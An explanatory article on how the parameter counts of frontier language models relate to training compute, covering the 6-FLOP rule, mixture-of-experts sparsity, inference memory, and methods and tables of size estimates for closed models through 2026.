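# Why the parameter counts of frontier AI models have grown more slowly than compute

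## What are parameters, and how are they tied to compute?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets their values, and the finished model uses them to compute its output. For years, the parameter count was the usual measure of a model's size. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Since then, the computation used for training has grown much faster than the models. The largest models of 2026 took tens of times more computation to train than GPT-4 did in 2022, yet most estimates give them only a few times as many parameters, and the leading models seem to have shrunk between 2023 and 2024. The leading American developers no longer publish parameter counts, so nearly every figure for their models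 is an estimate or an unconfirmed report.

### Parameters, tokens and pretraining

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which stack many layers of the same form. Each layer has an attention part, which draws in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each position separately. Both work mainly by multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices, and the entries of those matrices make up almost all of the parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates the parameter count as 12 times the number of layers times the square of the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each position. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula gives about 174 billion parameters.

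Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The number of tokens per word depends on the language and on the software that splits the text. In the English web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token at every position in a vast body of text. After each batch, an algorithm shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens in pretraining, including repeats. Training covered less than half of the web pages in its main dataset, but went through all of Wikipedia more than three times. Further stages now follow pretraining, and the one that uses the most compute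 is usually reinforcement learning (RL training), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success.

### Six operations to train, two to run

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it, and this number depends on the model's parameter count.

When a token passes through the model, each parameter multiplies one number, and the chip adds the product to a running sum. One multiplication and one addition make 2 FLOP per parameter, so this forward pass costs about 2*N* FLOP per token for a model with *N* parameters. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook written at Google DeepMind, breaks the backward pass into two matrix multiplications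 for every one in the forward pass. One gives the correction for the parameters themselves. The other carries the error signal back to the previous layer, which needs it to compute its own corrections. Each costs as much as the forward multiplication did, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter and the total comes to 6:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³ because they use a slightly more exact parameter count, 174.6 billion. A computer performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need about ten years to do that many.

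Running a trained model, called inference, requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. For GPT-3, that is about 350 billion FLOP for each token it reads or writes. Processing 900 billion tokens would therefore use as much compute as training the model did.

The rule leaves out the compute that attention uses to compare each token with the tokens before it, which depends on the length of the text and not on the parameter count. Brown and colleagues ignored it because it was typically under 10% of the total for the models of the time. How To Scale Your Model estimates that these comparisons take as much compute as everything else combined once the text's length in tokens is about eight times the model's width. For a model with a width of around 8,000, that threshold is roughly 64,000 tokens. GPT-3's limit was far lower, at 2,048 tokens. An AI agent working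 through a large body of code can go well past the threshold, and the 2-FLOP rule then understates the compute needed to run the model, unless its designers have made attention more efficient. The factor of 6 remains standard for training. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying how models scale, still uses it, with an added term for sequence length.

The amount of training compute fixes only the product of parameters and training tokens. With ten times the compute, a developer can use ten times the parameters, ten times the tokens, or smaller increases in both. The compute-optimal size is the parameter count that yields the lowest prediction error for a given amount of training compute. Developers often deliberately train a smaller model on more tokens (overtraining) because it needs less compute to process each token once people are using it.

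### Total and active parameters

In their 2020 compute calculations, Brown and colleagues listed the fraction of each model's parameters that take part in processing each token. The fraction is 1 for GPT-3 and one half for T5, a Google model with separate halves for input and output. It matters much more now than it did in 2020, because it is far lower in many of the largest models.

A standard, or dense, transformer has one feed-forward block in each layer that every token goes through. A mixture-of-experts, or sparse, model has many such blocks side by side, called experts, and a small router network that sends each token to a few of them. The active parameters are the ones a token passes through, while the total parameters include every expert.

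A hypothetical change to GPT-3 shows how much total and active parameter counts can differ. About 58 billion of GPT-3's parameters are in attention and 116 billion are in the feed-forward blocks. Suppose engineers replaced each feed-forward block with 32 experts, each half the size of the block, and the router picked two of them for each token. Two half-size experts do as much arithmetic as the original block, so the active parameters would stay at 174 billion. The total would be 58 billion for attention plus 32 × 58 billion for the experts, or 1.9 trillion. This is 11 times the active count, which some writers would call "11x sparsity".

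Training and running this imaginary model would take about the same number of FLOP per token as GPT-3 does, because the experts not used for a token do no arithmetic for it. So *N* stands for active parameters in both rules. But all 1.9 trillion parameters have to be loaded in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts, and a system serving hundreds of people at once will use most of them at every step. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, they take up 3.8 terabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for GPT-3. The model also needs some extra communication between chips, which must send each token to whichever chip holds its experts and then collect the results.

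Two trillion-parameter models can therefore use very different amounts of compute. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted that some mixture-of-experts models had passed a trillion parameters, while the largest publicly known dense model was Google's PaLM, at 540 billion.

### What happens when a model runs

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the user's entire input in parallel. In decode, it generates the answer, usually one token at a time because each new token depends on the one before, though some systems generate a few tokens per step. Both phases use the same parameters but load the hardware quite differently.

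The system stores intermediate results for each token the model has processed, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the entire text for every new token. These results are kept in the KV cache, named for the "keys and values" that attention looks up. The cache grows with the length of the text, and every user needs a separate one. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, the weights take 26 gigabytes and the cache for a single text of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 gigabytes, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*. The caches for four such texts therefore take about as much memory as the weights. Newer designs have much smaller caches.

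Weights and caches are both stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to an AI chip. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) explains that the chip has to move them from HBM into its arithmetic circuits at every step. In prefill, one transfer of the weights serves hundreds or thousands of input tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed. The same transfer serves only one token per user in decode, and the arithmetic circuits can be idle most of the time while data is moved. Operators therefore process many users' requests together. For a dense model on Google's TPU v5e chip, *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that arithmetic becomes the limit in decode at about 240 simultaneous requests, while a single ordinary prompt is enough to pass that point during prefill.

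Large models do not fit into the HBM of one chip, so operators divide them among several. Pope and colleagues, for example, spread PaLM over 64 chips. The chips then have to exchange partial results for every token, which works well only over very fast links. A group of chips connected by such links is called a scale-up system. Nvidia's older scale-up systems are servers with 8 chips, and its newer ones are racks with 72. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of notes on AI hardware and scaling, puts the total HBM at 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes for each of the older servers and 14 to 20 terabytes for each rack.

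Total and active parameters are therefore limited by different resources. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov argues that most of the cost of serving a model comes from its active parameters and KV cache, so developers can add total parameters at little extra cost until the model starts to fill the memory of a scale-up system.

### Three meanings of "compute"

People who write that "compute" has outgrown model size may have any of three quantities in mind.

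One measure of compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a single model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that this number has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. As of mid-2026, the largest training run in its records was xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as many as GPT-3.

Another is the stock of chips that a developer can use. This is a capacity, measured in FLOP per second, and multiplying it by running time gives a number of FLOP. Epoch AI counts the stock in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's peak speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI went from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold rise. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of that capacity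 for research and training and half to serve its products. For 2024, Epoch AI found that most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

The world's stock of AI chips is larger still. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the running total. The rest went to other developers, social networks' recommendation systems, scientific models and other uses.

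A developer's chips only loosely constrain the training compute of any one model, as a rough calculation shows. An H100 can perform just under 2,000 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision. If all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 had worked at that peak on a single model, they would have matched Grok 4's training compute in about 40 hours. Real runs fall well short of peak speed and often use more precise, slower arithmetic, so a week or so is more realistic, but developers typically spend months on a large model. Lee (2025) makes a similar comparison in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, where the figure in the title is for one month at a single site.

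### Is a lag surprising?

Model size has fallen further behind the stock of chips, whether one developer's or the world's, than behind other measures of compute. This gap is the easiest to explain, because no formula links a company's stock of chips to the size of its biggest model. A company that triples its chips may run three times as many experiments or serve three times as many customers with a model of the same size.

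The training compute of a single model is a stricter basis for comparison, because the 6-FLOP rule applies to it. The rule gives no reason to expect parameters to grow as fast as compute, since training on more tokens also uses compute. If a developer increases parameters and tokens in equal proportion, 100 times the compute allows 10 times as many of each. Lohn concluded that a model scaled this way that costs 100 times as much to train costs about 10 times as much to run.

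By this arithmetic, parameter counts should grow more slowly than compute. Growth slower than the square root of compute needs further explanation, and a fall in size needs it even more. Lohn recalled that trillion-parameter models had seemed imminent until Google's Chinchilla, with only 70 billion parameters, performed better by training on more data. By the end of 2023, the best models often had fewer parameters than their predecessors. Lohn suspected that companies were using even fewer parameters relative to training data than Chinchilla did, to save on running costs. He thought that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, might reduce sizes further.

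Some models may have fewer parameters than forecasters expected because their developers used less training compute than expected. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times more training compute than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 broke this pattern in 2025. To continue it, OpenAI would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. Any comparison of parameters and compute therefore has to match each model's size to the compute used to train it. It also has to treat active and total parameters separately, because the 6-FLOP rule ties only active parameters to compute.

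## How large are today's frontier models, and how can outsiders tell?

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, so outsiders can count the parameters. Three of the largest open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones for Kimi K3. Alibaba's Qwen team lists 2.4 trillion total and 95 billion active for Qwen3.8 Max. DeepSeek lists 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active for V4 Pro, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) lists the August version at 1.65 trillion total with the same active count. The three models have about 27, 25 and 33 times as many total parameters as active ones, respectively. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in October 2026, and The Next Web reported that the model has a trillion parameters.

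Arithmetic confirms the Qwen figures. The model has 92 layers with 512 experts each, and it represents each position in the text with 8,192 numbers. An expert reduces these to 2,048 numbers and then expands them again. Experts of this kind normally contain three matrices of 8,192 by 2,048, or about 50 million parameters. Multiplying by 512 experts and 92 layers gives 2.37 trillion, so the experts hold nearly all of the model's parameters. Each token passes through only 11 experts per layer, which use 51 billion parameters across all layers. Most of the other 44 billion active parameters are in the attention parts. Kimi K3 has a similar design, and Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that its router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token.

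Kimi K3 is slightly behind the frontier. Moonshot AI acknowledged in its launch post that the model performed worse overall than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Models like these two are closed, so outsiders have to infer their sizes from what a paying customer can observe.

### Speed and price

Customers can see a model's speed and price, both of which depend on its size. A smaller model has fewer weights to read from memory at each decode step, so it can generate text faster on the same hardware, and its operator can charge less for it.

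Erdil (2024) applied this reasoning to two leading models of late 2024 in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an issue of Epoch AI's newsletter. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 output tokens per second per user and charged $10 per million output tokens. Its older GPT-4 Turbo reached at most 55 tokens per second and cost $30 per million, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. GPT-4o was therefore probably much smaller than GPT-4.

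Erdil used an Epoch AI model of serving costs to estimate how much smaller GPT-4o is than GPT-4. The model calculates which combinations of speed and price an operator could offer with GPT-4 or hypothetical scaled-down versions of it, assuming that an hour on an Nvidia H200 chip costs $3. A model would have to be far smaller than GPT-4 to be served comfortably at more than 100 tokens per second. The exact size depends on OpenAI's markup over the cost of the chips, because the higher the markup, the cheaper the model must be to run at a given price. Erdil settled on about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or about 200 billion parameters if GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion, a widely reported figure that OpenAI has never confirmed. Erdil warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

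The estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain. Anthropic served it at about 60 tokens per second and charged $15 per million output tokens. Erdil thought a company with a highly optimised setup might just break even serving the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. Anthropic presumably wanted a healthy margin, so Sonnet had to be much smaller than GPT-4. Its speed also held up well on inputs of 100,000 tokens. Erdil called 400 billion parameters a reasonable guess and gave no error range.

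It was at least plausible that models this small could compete, because Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion) already scored better overall than the original GPT-4 on a combination of benchmarks.

This method requires assumptions about the company's chips, the number of requests it processes together and its profit margin, none of which outsiders can see. Erdil's calculation also scaled GPT-4 down as a whole, so it would probably miss extra experts in a sparse model, which Nesov argues add little to the cost of serving.

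### Stored facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from the number of obscure facts it can recall. A model can't work out the year a minor museum opened the way it can work out a sum, so its weights have to store the date. Even if the context narrows the date to a span of 500 years, storing the exact year takes about 9 bits. Earlier experiments found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that recalls more facts should have more parameters.

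The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, supplied 557 of them, many of which ask when an institution was founded. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's subfield and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. Li sorted the questions into tiers by giving them to six models, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly, and the questions that all six got wrong went into the hardest tier. An audit later removed 89 questions, mostly because they could refer to more than one person or place.

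Li then tested 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line to their scores:

accuracy ≈ 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Ten times as many parameters add about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Li uses this line to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, averaged over the tiers. The published estimates imply that the line's intercept is 0.242. Subtracting that from 0.826 and dividing by the slope, 0.159, gives 3.67. Ten to the power of 3.67 is about 4,700, so the estimate is 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion, parameters.

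The line fits well, with an R² of 0.91, meaning that size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. But because the models span four orders of magnitude, the line can still be far off for a single model. Each additional percentage point of accuracy raises the estimated size by about 16%, so five points double it. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% band extends about 3.2-fold in each direction. Some errors were much larger. The line put one of Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron models at 490 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at only 18 billion.

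Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, the score followed total parameters (R² of 0.67) more closely than active parameters (0.41). This makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts, including those that a given token skips. The true difference is probably smaller. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), a replication of the paper's first version, points out that most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and that such a narrow range lowers R² by itself. Measured by typical prediction error, active parameters were only about 13% worse. Total parameters still fit better, so this method can detect experts that barely affect a model's price.

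The method also works only if the relationship between score and size is the same for older and newer models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, open models of a given size have gained about two percentage points a month, so a good score on it reveals little about a model's size. Li found no such drift in factual recall among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. That result held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC ran.

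Among closed models, GPT-5.5 has the highest estimates, at 4.7 trillion parameters for the standard version and 5.3 trillion for the Pro version. Claude Fable 5 follows at 3.5 trillion and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3 trillion. Several models are estimated at near 2 trillion, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. The 90% bands run from 1.5 to 15 trillion for GPT-5.5 and from 1.1 to 11 trillion for Claude Fable 5. Li cautions that the true uncertainty is wider above a trillion parameters, where the fitted line depends on DeepSeek V4 Pro and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 models. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max would now be good additions to the fit in that range.

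### Refusals and scoring rules

A model that declines to answer gets no credit, even if it has stored the fact, so the method underestimates the size of models that often refuse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, which corresponds to about 1.1 trillion parameters on Li's line. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, which corresponds to about 50 billion. Anthropic is very unlikely to have made Sonnet more than twenty times smaller in one generation. In the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. The estimate for Claude Opus without reasoning also falls as refusals become more frequent, from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

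GPT-4.1 is at the other extreme. When it doesn't know the answer to a hard question, it gives a wrong one 98 to 99% of the time. It therefore misses almost no correct answers by declining to respond, and it occasionally guesses right. Its estimated size of 2.2 trillion parameters is twice that of the later GPT-5.4, but this is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 is the larger model.

Long training might also inflate the estimates. Li's line puts Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B at about four times their actual size, and Erdil cites Llama 3 70B as an example of overtraining. If extra training stores more facts in each parameter, size estimates for heavily overtrained closed models will also be too high.

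Scoring rules can affect the estimates even more than these differences between models. In the first version of the paper, wrong answers cost a model points, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's text. This floor lifted the scores of small models, which give many wrong answers to hard questions. That made the line too shallow, so high scores translated into parameter counts that were much too large. After they removed the floor and 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% band from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion, close to the 1.3 trillion estimated for GPT-5.

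In a reply to their analysis, Li explained that AI agents had generated the paper and its code in about four days. Ten combinations of scoring rule and calibration set gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and Li conceded that the method could not yet size closed models reliably. The revised version, which gives 4.7 trillion, drops the penalty for wrong answers, a simpler rule that leaves less room for tuning. But the threefold band only measures how far open models scatter around the line under that one rule, and Li notes that other penalties still change some estimates two- or threefold. GPT-5.5 very likely has more than a trillion parameters, but it is much less certain that it is more than twice the size of GPT-5, as the revised figures suggest.

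### Memorised texts

Almost every training set contains *Hamlet*, the Bible and *Alice in Wonderland*, often many times. Larger models memorise more of such texts word for word. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses this relationship to set lower bounds on the sizes of 21 closed models.

Nikolić gave each model 4- to 24-word fragments of 37 famous texts and asked for the next word. Four obscure texts served as a baseline for how well the model predicts words it has not memorised. The test used six fragment lengths, 100 fragments of each length per text and five phrasings of the request, or 123,000 queries per model.

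Nikolić derived two lower bounds from the results and kept the higher one:

- One comes from a fitted curve. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, condenses a model's 444 accuracy scores into a single index *z*, chosen to separate the models as much as possible. For 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size in billions was about 41 × e^(0.62*z*), with an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size, so half of the curve's estimate serves as the bound.
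- The other comes from direct comparisons with the same 19 models. If the closed model beats a dense model across the 37 texts by more than chance would explain, the dense model's size becomes a bound.

A sparse model uses only some of its parameters to predict each word, so Nikolić argues that it can't memorise more than a dense model with the same total. For 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the lower bound never exceeded the true size, but it isn't guaranteed to hold. It came close to failing for WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has 176 billion parameters. The curve gave 302 billion, and the bound was valid only because that figure was halved to 151 billion.

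Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest bound of the closed models, at 433 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all have bounds of 405 billion, the size of the largest dense models in the comparison. GPT-5.3 has a bound of 217 billion, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 each have a bound of 111 billion.

Li's estimate for GPT-4.1 is about twenty times the lower bound from Nikolić's test. The two figures are compatible because a lower bound doesn't limit how much larger the model can be. The test gives a lower bound of 111 billion parameters for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, a sparse model with a trillion parameters, and 405 billion for Kimi K2.5, which is about the same size. Across the 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the bound ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, with no pattern that could be used to calculate the true size from the bound.

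The bound also depends on which models are used for comparison. The 111 billion figure is the size of Cohere's Command A, a dense model that GPT-4.1 clearly beat. GPT-4.1 did not clearly beat the next larger model in the set, which has 124 billion parameters. The next size after that is 405 billion, so many different models can end up with the same bound.

The bound casts some doubt on the higher estimates for GPT-4.1. If the model had 2.2 trillion parameters, 111 billion would be only 5% of its size, a lower share than in any of the open models. At 700 billion, near the bottom of Li's range, the share would be 16%, which is not unusual. Sixteen models are too few to rule out 2 trillion, but the lower half of the range looks more likely.

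Nikolić reads the equal bounds for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 as a sign that OpenAI has held its models to a strict parameter limit. The open models give little support for this. Two of them have a trillion parameters each, but their bounds differ by a factor of almost four, so GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 could differ greatly in size despite their equal bounds.

The lower bounds are more useful for models that refuse a lot. Claude Sonnet 4's score on the factual questions corresponds to about 50 billion parameters, far below the 405 billion that Nikolić gives as its minimum. Claude Haiku 4.5 recalls fewer facts than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which suggests a smaller model, but its lower bound is higher, at 49 billion parameters against 35 billion. Anthropic may well have made Haiku larger while training it to be more cautious.

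GPT-4o is the only model for which all three methods give a figure. Its speed and price suggest 100 to 400 billion parameters. Its factual score of 65.4% corresponds to about 390 billion on Li's line, with a range of roughly 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. The memorised texts imply at least 111 billion. A size between 120 and 400 billion would fit all three.

### Unconfirmed reports and Musk's statements

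The largest figures in circulation come from unconfirmed reports rather than any of these methods. The reports give both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos about 10 trillion parameters, presumably in total. Li's frontier estimates include neither model. Ten trillion would be about twice the central estimate for GPT-5.5 and 3.6 times the size of Kimi K3, which is plausible for newer and more capable models.

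Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has been more open than the heads of other American developers. In November 2025, he said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters, and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. Musk is in a position to know, but xAI has not released the weights that would confirm his figures. They also allow a rare check on the factual-recall method, which estimates 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and 2 trillion for Grok 4. If Musk's figure is right, those estimates are too low by a factor of about 1.5, the same as the method's typical error for open models.

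The table lists the main figures. The first four rows describe models with public weights, and the figures in the other rows are estimates, lower bounds or claims.

| Model | Parameters | Method or origin | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion total, 104 billion active | Published by Moonshot AI | Rounding only |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 2.4 trillion total, 95 billion active | Published by Qwen | Rounding only |
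| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion total, 49 billion active | Published by DeepSeek | Rounding only |
| Mistral Large 4 | About 1 trillion total | Press report on the open weights | Rounded figure |
| GPT-4o | About 200 billion | Speed and price (Erdil) | Factor of 2 or more |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 400 billion | Speed and price (Erdil) | A guess with no stated range |
| GPT-5.5 | About 4.7 trillion | Stored facts (Li) | 1.5 to 15 trillion; scoring rules add more |
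| Claude Fable 5 | About 3.5 trillion | Stored facts (Li) | 1.1 to 11 trillion; refusals may lower it |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 3 trillion | Stored facts (Li) | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | About 2.2 trillion | Stored facts (Li) | 0.7 to 6.9 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | At least 111 billion | Memorised texts (Nikolić) | Could be many times larger |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 1.6 trillion | Stored facts (Li) | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion; refusals may lower it |
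| Claude Opus 4.6 | At least 433 billion | Memorised texts (Nikolić) | Could be several times larger |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | At least 405 billion | Memorised texts (Nikolić) | Could be several times larger |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 3 trillion | Stated by Elon Musk | Weights not public |
| Grok 5 | 6 trillion | Stated by Elon Musk in advance | Plans may have changed |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos | About 10 trillion each | Unconfirmed reports | Unknown |

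## How far has model size fallen behind compute?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 3,000 times as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020. If the unconfirmed reports of 10 trillion parameters are right, it has about 57 times as many parameters. Since GPT-4, compute has grown about 47-fold and parameter count five- to sixfold. Compute has grown faster than size on almost any comparison, but how much faster depends on which models one compares and whether one counts total or active parameters.

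### The thousandfold rise and the forecasts it inspired

GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018. GPT-3 had 1,500 times as many two years later. The next largest model in a chart from NVIDIA (2021) is Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17.2 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's size.

The same chart carries the caption "100 trillion parameters models by 2023". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented it in a speech in April 2021 (Rev, *NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Event with CEO Jensen Huang Transcript April 12*, 2021). He said that model sizes were doubling every two and a half months, and that Nvidia expected multi-trillion-parameter models by 2022 and models above 100 trillion by 2023. As a "very loose comparison", he added that the human brain has about 125 trillion synapses. Later that year Cerebras, a maker of very large AI chips, announced hardware for "brain-scale" networks of 120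 trillion parameters. Cerebras was describing what its machines could hold, not forecasting model sizes, but it assumed that somebody would want such a model.

Huang's own figures suggest that the 100-trillion forecast failed for lack of compute. He said that a trillion-parameter model would take three to four months to train on Selene, Nvidia's supercomputer. A dense model with 100 trillion parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, would have taken 25 to 33 years. Training it on only 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3 used, would still have required 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at over 10²⁶ FLOP is xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025. Nobody was close to having enough compute for a dense model of that size in 2023, whether or not it would have been worth training.

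### Sparse models and GPT-4

In January 2021, Google reached 1.6 trillion parameters with the Switch Transformer, a sparse model that sent each token to one expert per layer. Training it took about a quarter of GPT-3's compute. Later that year, Alibaba researchers trained M6-10T, a sparse model with 10 trillion parameters, on 512 GPUs in ten days. The multi-trillion-parameter models Huang predicted therefore arrived on time, but they were research projects that few people used.

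GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a mass-market product with a total parameter count of about that size. A leak put the total at 1.8 trillion parameters, with about 280 billion active. OpenAI has confirmed neither number.

### The reversal of 2023 and 2024

GPT-4 was about ten times the size of GPT-3 and came two years and nine months later. Erdil calculated that if this trend had continued, the leading models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by December 2024, though the exact rate gives a little under 8 trillion. Instead, the leading models got smaller. Erdil estimates that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. The largest leading model with public weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was less than a quarter of GPT-4's reported size.

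Training compute did not shrink with model size. Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, two and a half times as much as GPT-4. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, nearly twice GPT-4's compute.

The reversal is much clearer in total parameters than in active ones. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so all 405 billion of its parameters are active, compared with the 280 billion reported for GPT-4. GPT-4o probably has fewer total and active parameters than GPT-4, since its active parameters can't exceed its total of roughly 200 billion.

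### The return to larger models

Erdil expected the shrinkage to be temporary, and gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. That forecast looks about right. Musk's figure for Grok 3 is well above GPT-4's reported size, but Li's estimate for GPT-5, near 2 trillion parameters, is too close to GPT-4's to tell which model is larger.

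Published parameter counts reached 2.8 trillion in 2026 with Kimi K3, and estimates and leaked figures for closed models went much higher. TechInsights (2026), an analyst firm, estimates that Claude Mythos 5 has 10 trillion parameters. TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, a Chinese article from August, gives about 8 trillion, but it deserves little weight because it also attributes Mythos to OpenAI. A figure of 10 trillion for GPT-6 Astra comes from leaks on the social network X, which Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* relayed before the model's release. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

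The table puts sizes next to training compute where both are available.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | Same (dense) | About 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | Same (dense) | About 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | Same (dense) | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | A small fraction | 8 × 10²² |
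| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | Same (dense) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion (leak) | 280 billion (leak) | 2 × 10²⁵ (estimate) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 200 billion (estimate) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | Same (dense) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3 trillion (Musk) | Undisclosed | 5 × 10²⁶ (estimate) |
| Kimi K3 | Mid-2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Undisclosed |
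| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 10 trillion (leak) | Undisclosed | 9.4 × 10²⁶ (estimate) |

### Four to five times a year

Epoch AI analyzed models released up to May 2024 and concluded that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. The rate was 4.1-fold for all notable models since 2010. For the ten largest language models at any time, it was about fivefold from mid-2020 onwards, with a 90% interval from 3.1 to 7.3. As a check, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 to GPT-4's release date. Fourfold growth gives 10²⁵ FLOP and fivefold growth gives 3 × 10²⁵, on either side of its estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. *Trends in AI* (2026), which Epoch AI updated in November, still gives the fivefold rate and puts total growth since 2020 at about 10,000-fold.

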